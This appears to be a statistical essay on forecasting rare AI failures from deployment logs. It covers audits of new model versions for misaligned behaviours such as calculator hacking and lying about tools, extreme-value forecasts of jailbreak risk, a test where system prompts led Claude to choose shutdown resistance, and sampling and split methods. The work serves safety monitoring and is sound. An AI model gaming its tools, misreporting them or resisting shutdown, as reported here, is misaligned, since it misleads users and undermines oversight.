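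The forecast rates were typically close to the actual rates. OpenAI gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, with errors roughly ten times larger in the tail. Across 60 combinations of failure and model, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Part of that correlation arises because some failures are always much more common than others, which a forecaster could learn from the previous model's traffic.

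For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. It gave the better forecast for 11 of 20 kinds of failure, but its average score was slightly worse, so the study's main hypothesis failed. It was better for most failures whose rates changed substantially. The team revised its GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release, but before looking at the outcomes.

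The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, with a predicted rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies and an actual rate of 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the test environment and the real product. Since those differences can affect every replayed conversation, replaying more conversations would have made the forecast more precise but not more accurate.

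### The threshold for finding new failures

After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues audited the 700,000 real conversations for new kinds of misaligned behaviour and found none. They assumed the audit needs at least ten cases to detect a new kind. If the conversations were sampled independently, a kind occurring at their threshold of 2.86 per 100,000, explained earlier, would appear 20 times on average, with a 0.5 percent chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The 0.5 percent comes from assuming at most ten new kinds and allowing a 5 percent chance of missing any that exceeded the threshold.

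The limit on the number of kinds has little effect on the threshold. Allowing 100 new kinds instead of ten would raise it only to 3.4. If the auditors recognised a random 80 percent of the cases in the sample, the original threshold would rise to 3.6.

The threshold applies to traffic in the two sampled weeks. It may be too low for the long-run rate, because a template or event that causes a failure may not have occurred in those weeks.

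Suppose a failure comes only from occasional events, each of which adds ten cases to the sample. One event is then enough for the audit to detect the failure. If the sample contains an average of μ cases, it contains an average of μ/10 events, and the chance of no event is e^(−μ/10). This is 0.5 percent when μ is 53, so the threshold becomes 53/700,000, or about 7.6 per 100,000. If the number of cases per event varies randomly around an average of ten, the threshold is about 9.6 per 100,000, because some events will produce fewer than ten cases.

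Individual users are unlikely to produce such groups, because thinning leaves few conversations from any one person. If the sample contained one conversation in 10,000, a person would need about 100,000 failing conversations in two weeks to contribute ten failures to it. If a million people used a template that made the model fail one time in ten, the template could produce that many. A faulty search tool could too, as could a news event that led many people to ask the same question.

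The assumption that the audit notices every failure with ten cases is harder to check. The evidence for it is that the method would have caught calculator hacking. But the rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was the highest of any misaligned behaviour OpenAI reported in the study, so catching it doesn't show that the audit would notice a failure that occurred only ten times. Williams and colleagues call the calculator hacking result limited evidence from one relatively common behaviour.

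### How bursts can help discovery

Grouping raises the threshold for reliable detection, but it can help an audit find failures that are too rare to detect reliably. A new failure that appears five times on average in the sample of 700,000 has a long-run rate of about 0.7 per 100,000, well below the threshold. If the cases are independent, the chance that at least ten appear is 3 percent. If they come in groups of ten, one group is enough to reach ten cases, and the chance of at least one group is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39 percent.

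| Cases in each sampled group | Rate with a 0.5% chance of being missed (per 100,000) | Chance of reaching ten cases when five are expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 3% |
| 2 | 3.6 | 11% |
| 5 | 5.3 | 26% |
| 10 | 7.6 | 39% |
| 100 | 76 | 5% |

Grouping makes the number of cases vary more, so a sample is more likely to reach ten cases when the average is low and less likely when the average is high. For groups of ten, the effect reverses at an average of about 11 cases per sample.

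Very large groups help much less. With groups of 100, the chance of discovery falls to 5 percent, because most samples contain no group and the extra 90 cases in a group are unnecessary. When discovery requires ten cases, groups of about ten are the most useful.

This benefit depends on auditors needing several cases to notice a failure. If one case were enough, auditors would find a failure with five expected cases 99 percent of the time if the cases were independent, but only 39 percent of the time if they came in groups of ten. Needing several cases is realistic for a failure that nobody has thought of, because one odd reply can look like a grader's mistake, while ten similar replies on the same day suggest a common cause.

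A burst can therefore help a developer discover that a failure exists while making it harder to measure how often it happens. Suppose an audit finds ten cases, an observed rate of 1.4 per 100,000, and all ten come from one event. The calculation used earlier for the attack on Hugging Face gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.04 to 8 per 100,000 for the long-run rate.

### Public data and repeated prompts

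*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests whether WildChat can replace OpenAI's private traffic, which outside researchers can't sample. Sheahan and Carroll drew about 100,000 WildChat conversations at random and had five OpenAI models write new final replies. They note that a failure with a rate of about 3 per 100,000 has a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in a sample of that size.

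That figure is correct for independent conversations, and for failures that are common enough in WildChat itself. It is less reliable for failures in use more generally, because WildChat repeats some prompts so often that even a random sample contains many copies of them. Naous and colleagues found one template in 81,196 of its conversations, so a random tenth of the collection would contain roughly 8,000 copies. If a failing template produced ten failures in the sample on average, the overall failure rate would have to be about 30 per 100,000 for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

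Some repeated prompts also give a model little opportunity to fail. Sheahan and Carroll report that 3 percent of the sampled conversations consisted of a single greeting. Those 3,000 or so conversations provide almost no evidence of whether a model lies about its tools.

WildChat still gave useful forecasts. Williams and colleagues found that they were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent OpenAI traffic. But for the six failures most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large as for other failures. They suggest this is because WildChat lacks agent tasks, which more samples from the same collection wouldn't fix.

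### Confidence intervals for small proportions

If a log does contain a few failures, a developer can calculate a confidence interval for the failure rate using the effective sample size instead of the number of sessions. The usual interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, works badly for this purpose. *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys* (Franco, Little and colleagues, 2018) compared it with seven alternatives, partly because the US Census Bureau uses it for the American Community Survey.

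The alternatives were designed for independent data. To adapt them to clustered data, an analyst replaces the sample size n with the effective sample size and the number of failures X with the observed rate times the effective sample size. The result needn't be a whole number. For example, the Wilson interval at 95 percent confidence, with z = 1.96 and observed rate r, is

(X + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± [z√n / (n + z²)] × √( r(1 − r) + z²/(4n) ).

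The next table applies several methods to the earlier log of a million sessions in which three clusters had 20 failures each. The design effect is 20, so n is 50,000 and X is 3. The last column gives the upper limit when X is 0, as a multiple of 1/n.

| Interval | Lower limit (per million) | Upper limit (per million) | Upper limit with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual (Wald) | −8 | 128 | 0 |
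| Wilson | 20 | 176 | 3.8/n |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 17 | 160 | 2.5/n |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 22 | 175 | 3.7/n |
| Clopper-Pearson | 12 | 175 | 3.7/n |

The uniform prior treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, while the Jeffreys prior gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities and, with independent data, contains the true rate at least 95 percent of the time. For a log with no failures, most of the upper limits exceed 3/n because the intervals are two-sided and allow only a 2.5 percent chance of error at the upper end.

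Franco and colleagues simulated samples of 30 to 280 people, in clusters of up to seven, with true proportions of 5, 10 and 30 percent. In many cases, the usual interval contained the true proportion much less than 95 percent of the time, even with the true effective sample size. The other intervals performed well with the true effective sample size, but could fall short when it was estimated from clustered data. The researchers recommend the Wilson and uniform-prior intervals, and rate the Jeffreys interval nearly as highly. They recommend Clopper-Pearson only when avoiding an interval that is too narrow is the top priority.

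Their main improvement was a better estimate of the effective sample size. They estimated a single ρ for the whole sample and put it into a version of Kish's formula, instead of measuring the variance between clusters directly. This introduces some bias, because ρ may differ between parts of a population, but makes the estimate much less noisy. For samples of about 200 people with a true ρ of 0.25, the method reduced the typical error in the effective sample size by 6 to 56 percent.

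Franco and colleagues simulated proportions far above a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, but the expected number of failures in the effective sample is a better basis for comparison. The lowest such number in their simulations was about one, so a log with three expected failures in its effective sample is within their range. A log with no observed failures is outside it because they set aside samples with an estimated variance of zero. The observed failure rate in such a log is also zero, so the formula for the effective sample size divides zero by zero.

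For a log without failures, the analyst has to use an assumed detection-equivalent sample size instead, and that assumption affects the upper limit much more than the type of interval does. Choosing among intervals other than the usual one changes the limit by a factor of about 1.5. Reducing n from a million to 2,000, as in the first example of this section, raises it by a factor of 500.

A point estimate also depends on the effective sample size. Williams and colleagues avoid forecasts of zero by adding half a failure, which gives (K + ½)/(N + 1) for K failures in N conversations. With no failures in 200,000 independent conversations, the estimate is 0.25 per 100,000. If those conversations were equivalent to only 2,000 independent ones, the estimate would be 25 per 100,000.

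### Stratified sampling

A developer can also improve the evidence by choosing which sessions to grade. In stratified sampling, the developer divides the log into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. This may make rare failures much easier to find if the developer has a rough idea which strata contain them.

Suppose a log of 100 million sessions contains 100 failures, and the developer can grade 100,000 sessions. A classifier that takes little compute flags 100,000 sessions as risky, including 90 of the failures. A uniform sample would contain about 100 flagged sessions and 0.1 failures on average. If the developer instead drew half the graded sessions from the flagged group, it would find about 45 failures.

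To estimate the overall rate, the developer has to correct for the extra attention to flagged sessions. If Wₕ is a stratum's share of the log, nₕ the number of sessions graded in it and fₕ the number of failures found, the estimate is

Σ Wₕ fₕ / nₕ.

A failure among the 50,000 flagged sessions then adds 0.02 per million to the estimated rate, while one among the 50,000 unflagged sessions would add 20 per million.

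| Flagged sessions graded | Failures found, on average | Effective sessions | Upper bound for unflagged sessions if none fail (per million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (uniform sample) | 0.1 | 100,000 | 30 |
| 8,700 | 7.8 | 835,000 | 33 |
| 50,000 | 45 | 496,000 | 60 |
| 100,000 | 90 | No overall estimate | None |

The allocation in the second row has the largest effective sample size. It sets the number of sessions graded from each stratum in proportion to the stratum's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its scores. Grading 100,000 sessions this way gives as precise an estimate as grading 835,000 drawn uniformly. To find this split, the developer would need to guess the failure rates in advance.

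Grading only flagged sessions finds the most failures but leaves the other 99.9 percent of the log unexamined. The International Plant Protection Convention describes the same tradeoff for inspecting shipments. Inspectors who look only where they expect pests are more likely to find them, but can't use the result to estimate how much of the shipment is infested.

The last column also shows a drawback of relying on the classifier. If it misses some kind of failure completely, those failures are all in the unflagged sessions, and a sample split evenly between the groups gives a bound twice as high as a uniform sample would. Stratified sampling works best for failures that resemble known ones, so a developer looking for unknown failures still needs many unflagged sessions.

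Stratifying by template can help even if the developer doesn't know which sessions are risky. Suppose ten templates have 90,000 sessions each, and another 9,990 templates have ten sessions each. A uniform sample of 10,000 sessions would include about 9,000 from the ten popular templates and cover only about 965 different templates in total. Grading one session from each template instead would cover all 10,000 templates with the same amount of work.

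If a bad template always causes a failure, and popular templates are no more likely to be bad than others, this raises the detection-equivalent sample size from 965 to 10,000. It doesn't precisely estimate the failure rate per session, because the ten popular templates supply 90 percent of the traffic. The developer could grade more sessions from those ten to learn how often each one fails, but most of the estimate would still depend on only ten templates.

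## Forecasting the worst case from dependent sessions

Counting failures treats all clean sessions alike, although some prompts come much closer to causing a failure than others. Jones and colleagues measure this difference and use it to forecast failures. They start from each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows the behaviour in question. A thousand prompts may cause no failures, but if the elicitation probabilities of the riskiest ten rise steeply from one to the next, a hundred thousand prompts will probably include a much riskier one.

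They forecast three quantities. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts. Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of the n prompts once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

### A score with a straight tail

Elicitation probabilities can differ by many orders of magnitude, so Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

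ψ = −log(−log p).

The score rises with the probability p, from −2.63 at one in a million to −2.22 at one in 10,000 and 0.37 at one half.

Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that under fairly general conditions the highest of many independent values follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the type called Gumbel, for which log S is close to a straight line at high scores:

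log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. They estimate a and b by least squares from the ten highest scores in the test. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the tenth highest score marks the top 1 percent and the highest marks the top 0.1 percent.

To forecast the worst of n prompts, they look for the score Q that only one prompt in n exceeds. Since S(Q) is then 1/n,

log(1/n) = aQ + b.

The left side equals −log n, so

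Q = −(log n + b) / a.

The paper prints −(log n − b)/a instead, which has the wrong sign for b. Suppose the highest elicitation probability in a test of 1,000 prompts is one in 10,000, and the tenth highest is one in a million. The line through these two points has a = −5.68 and b = −19.5. For n = 1,000, the corrected formula gives 0.01 percent, the highest measured probability, while the printed formula gives 99 percent. Forecasts made with the printed formula would have been useless, so the mistake is presumably only in the printed equation.

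The corrected formula extends the example to larger numbers of prompts.

| Prompts | Highest score | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (from the test) | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (from the test) | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.41 | 1.7% |

Each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by the same factor, here two thirds.

Ten scores don't determine a line very precisely, even if they are independent. If the tail is exponential, a good estimate of how fast the scores rise has a standard error of about a third of its value. Raising or lowering that rate by a third moves the forecast for 100,000 prompts from 1.7 percent to about 0.5 or 4 percent. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts are sensitive to the particular test set and suggest adding estimates of uncertainty.

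### Accuracy with independent prompts

For their main tests, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 prompts for each question. To save computing time, the researchers usually measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, although many other answers could also be harmful.

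Forecasts of misuse risk at 90,000 prompts, based on 900 prompts, were within one order of magnitude of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across all test sizes, 72 percent of the worst-query forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts, the other 28 percent missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The average error fell with larger tests, from 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 prompts to 1.3 with 1,000.

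The researchers compared their method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The baseline's average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, and it underestimated the worst-query risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for their method. An unbiased method would underestimate half the time, so theirs tends to overestimate, which is the safer mistake for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

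The model wrote each prompt independently from the same instructions, so the ten highest scores came from ten separate draws. The forecasts therefore describe prompts that those instructions would produce. A different way of attacking the model could produce scores with a different tail.

There was some clustering in another experiment, which measured how often system prompts led Claude to choose misaligned answers, such as resisting a shutdown, in multiple-choice questions. Jones and colleagues combined 21 domains, 15 tones, three levels of specificity and three degrees of reliance on examples, and generated 35 system prompts for each of the 2,835 combinations. The worst-query forecasts were off by only 0.06 orders of magnitude on average. But a random test set of 1,000 of these prompts would cover about 840 combinations, and nearly all of those would appear again among 90,000 deployment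 prompts. The result is therefore good evidence about new system prompts in the same 21 domains, but much weaker evidence about a product in a different domain.

Jones and colleagues suggest that developers could build test sets from past use or a small beta test. Collecting prompts this way would no longer guarantee that they are independent.

### Ten high scores from one template

Suppose two logs each contain 1,000 prompts, and the highest elicitation probability in each is 1.2 percent. In the first log, the ten riskiest prompts are unrelated, and the tenth riskiest has an elicitation probability of 0.13 percent. In the second, the ten riskiest are all small variants of one jailbreak template, and the tenth riskiest has an elicitation probability of 1 percent.

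For simplicity, the line for each log passes through its first and tenth scores. For 100,000 prompts, the forecast worst-query risk is 14 percent from the first log and only 1.7 percent from the second. The second log gets the lower forecast even though nine of its ten riskiest prompts are riskier than their counterparts in the first.

The forecast is too low because the ten variants differ so little from one another. Their scores show how much small changes to one jailbreak matter, but the forecast depends on how much worse the next jailbreak might be. For that purpose the log has about one observation, which isn't enough to determine a slope. If small changes to a template had large effects, the forecast could be too high instead.

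### The extremal index

Clustering in future traffic also changes what a correctly fitted line predicts. Choose a threshold u so high that n values exceed it only τ times on average. If the values are independent, the chance that none exceeds it is about e^(−τ). Leadbetter, in *Extremes and Local Dependence in Stationary Sequences* (1983), considered sequences in which distant values are nearly independent but high values can occur close together. For such sequences, if the chance settles to a limit as n and u grow, the limit is

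e^(−θτ),

where θ is between 0 and 1. Leadbetter called θ the extremal index.

This chance is the same as for θn independent values. *Extremal Indices in the Series Scheme and their Applications* (Lebedev, 2020) explains that the maximum of n dependent values therefore grows like the maximum of θn independent ones, and that values above a high threshold arrive in clusters with an average size of 1/θ. The detection-equivalent sample size for finding at least one prompt above the threshold is also θn.

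If θ is 0.1, the riskiest of 90,000 prompts is like the riskiest of 9,000 independent ones. On the line from the first example, this lowers the forecast from 1.5 percent to 0.2 percent. Leadbetter showed that when θ is above zero, clustering doesn't change which of the three types of distribution the maximum follows. A developer who knows the line can therefore keep it and replace n with θn:

Q = −(log(θn) + b) / a.

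In one of Leadbetter's examples, each independent value appears twice, and the index is 1/2. By the same logic, if people send every prompt ten times, the index is 0.1. In another example, due to L. de Haan, each value is the larger of a new random draw and a fixed fraction of the previous value, which is more like a burst that fades. If the fraction is 0.9, one very high draw keeps the next few values high too, and the index is again 0.1.

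*Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (2019) describes a simple estimate of the index, the number of clusters above a threshold divided by the number of values above it. If 50 prompts from five templates exceed the threshold, the estimate is 0.1. Ten prompts from one template would give the same estimate, but it would be very unreliable because it would be based on only one cluster.

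The intra-cluster correlation can't replace this estimate, because values can be correlated overall without reaching extremes together. For example, *Some variations on the extremal index* (2021) describes bell-curve sequences whose correlations fade quickly enough with distance that their extremal index, θ, is 1. The average cluster size is usually 1/θ, but Abadi, Freitas and Freitas (2018), in *Dynamical counterexamples regarding the Extremal Index*, constructed processes in which it is not.

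A usage log fits the theory imperfectly. In Leadbetter's sequences, dependence fades as observations get further apart, whereas people may use one template at scattered times throughout a year. Lebedev generalises the index to collections with no obvious order, such as the parts of a complex system. An analyst could also put sessions with the same template next to each other, but that wouldn't help if every session had the same system prompt, because the first and last sessions would still depend on each other.

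Leadbetter also replaced each group of high values with a single event and showed that these events approach a Poisson process, as independent rare events would. This suggests that the developer can handle the ten variants of one jailbreak by keeping only the highest score from each template, fitting the line to the ten highest of those, and letting n be the number of templates instead of sessions. The forecast then assumes that future templates will have about as many variants as past ones, since a template with more variants has more chances to produce a high score.

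### Repetition and aggregate risk

Repeating a prompt can't raise the worst-query risk, because the copies all have the same elicitation probability. It can greatly raise the aggregate risk. If a prompt has an elicitation probability of 0.001 and people send it 5,000 times, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

The next table compares three sets of 5,000 sessions. All the prompts it doesn't mention are assumed never to cause a failure.

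| Risky prompts in 5,000 sessions | Worst-query risk | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt with p = 0.001, sent once | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| The same prompt, sent 5,000 times | 0.1% | 99.3% |
| One prompt with p = 0.5, sent once | 50% | 50% |

The second set is almost twice as likely as the third to produce a failure, but a developer who looked only at worst-query risk would consider the third set the most dangerous.

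The earlier finding that clustering makes a clean log more likely applies when the developer doesn't know which prompt people will repeat. If the developer knows they will repeat a risky one, clustering makes a failure more likely. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.001 and the rest have zero. If people send 5,000 different prompts, the chance of at least one failure is about 5 percent. If they send one randomly chosen prompt 5,000 times, it is about 1 percent, because the prompt is probably harmless. If the developer then learns that the prompt is risky, the estimate rises to 99.3 percent.

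Jones and colleagues tested aggregate forecasts with only mild repetition of prompts. They simulated deployments of up to 500,000 queries by drawing from their 100,000 prompts with replacement, so each prompt appeared an average of only five times in the largest one. Forecasts from 1,000 prompts had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the log-normal baseline. The researchers also found that aggregate risk can be high even when no single prompt has a high elicitation probability.

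Real templates can be far more popular. If the Zexy system prompt led to a failure once in 100,000 conversations, there would be about an 87 percent chance of at least one failure among its 200,698 conversations in WildChat-4.8M.

To allow for this, a developer can calculate aggregate risk by template. If template t has an elicitation probability of pₜ and people use it mₜ times, the chance of at least one failure is

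1 − Π (1 − pₜ)^(mₜ),

where the product runs over all templates. The developer can measure pₜ directly for the most popular templates by sampling many answers, and use the fitted line only for the rest. This works if the variants of a template have similar elicitation probabilities. If they don't, each variant needs its own term.

### Paraphrases on both sides of a split

Measuring a small elicitation probability by ordinary sampling is expensive, which is why Jones and colleagues mostly used one specific sentence as a proxy. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Rico Angell and colleagues, offers a cheaper way to measure the probability of any harmful answer. The researchers alter a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, then sample from the altered model. They count each harmful answer in proportion to

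(its probability under the original model) / (its probability under the altered model).

The average is an unbiased estimate for the original model. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match estimates from ordinary sampling.

Angell and colleagues then studied how wording affects risk. They had Grok-3 write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, giving 7,725 prompts. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the original wording had roughly a one in a million chance of getting a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 model, while the worst paraphrase had a 19 percent chance.

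To test whether these estimates could predict the risk of unseen prompts, the researchers randomly put 30 percent of the 7,725 prompts in an evaluation set and 70 percent in a deployment set. If F(u) is the share of evaluation prompts with a harm probability of at most u, their forecast of the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds u is

1 − F(u)ⁿ.

They report that this forecast closely matched the results in the deployment set.

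The paper describes a random split of the prompts and doesn't mention keeping paraphrases of the same request together. If the split ignored the original requests, it almost certainly put paraphrases of nearly every request on both sides. On average, a request would have 7.5 paraphrases in the evaluation set and 17.5 in the deployment set, and the chance that all 25 land in the deployment set is 0.7²⁵, or about one in 7,500. Most of the "unseen" prompts would then be new wordings of requests already in the evaluation set.

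Suppose that one of the 309 requests is far riskier than the others, and that all its paraphrases exceed u. A random split of the prompts would almost always put some of them in the evaluation set, so the forecast would reflect their risk. If the researchers had kept each request's paraphrases together when splitting, the evaluation set would have missed this request 70 percent of the time. In those cases, F(u) would be 1 and the forecast risk zero, because this method, unlike the fitted line, doesn't extrapolate beyond the highest value in the evaluation set.

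The formula also assumes that the n new prompts are independent. Suppose 1 percent of requests are risky in every wording and the rest are risky in none, and users send 250 prompts, made up of 25 paraphrases of each of ten requests. The formula gives a 92 percent chance that at least one prompt is risky. The true chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 percent.

The large effect of wording makes both problems less serious than these examples suggest. If paraphrases of one request can differ in risk by five orders of magnitude, the risk of one wording may be a poor guide to the risk of another, and the 7,725 prompts may contain much more information than 309 would. How much more depends on how strongly scores are correlated among paraphrases of the same request, which the paper doesn't report. Repeating the test with all paraphrases of a request kept on the same side of the split would show how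 well the forecasts work for new requests. This wouldn't require new sampling, because the researchers already have an estimate for every prompt.

Schwarzer and Niekum use a similar split to train agents whose worst failures are easier to forecast. They randomly divide each set of training tasks into a small part for fitting the forecast and a large part that simulates deployment. If several tasks were variants of one template, a random split could make the forecasts look more reliable than they would be for new kinds of task.

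How a developer should split a usage log depends on what they want to forecast. If next month's users will mostly reuse today's templates, a split with the same templates on both sides is realistic. To forecast the risk from new templates, the developer should keep each template on only one side, fit the line to earlier weeks, and test it on later ones.
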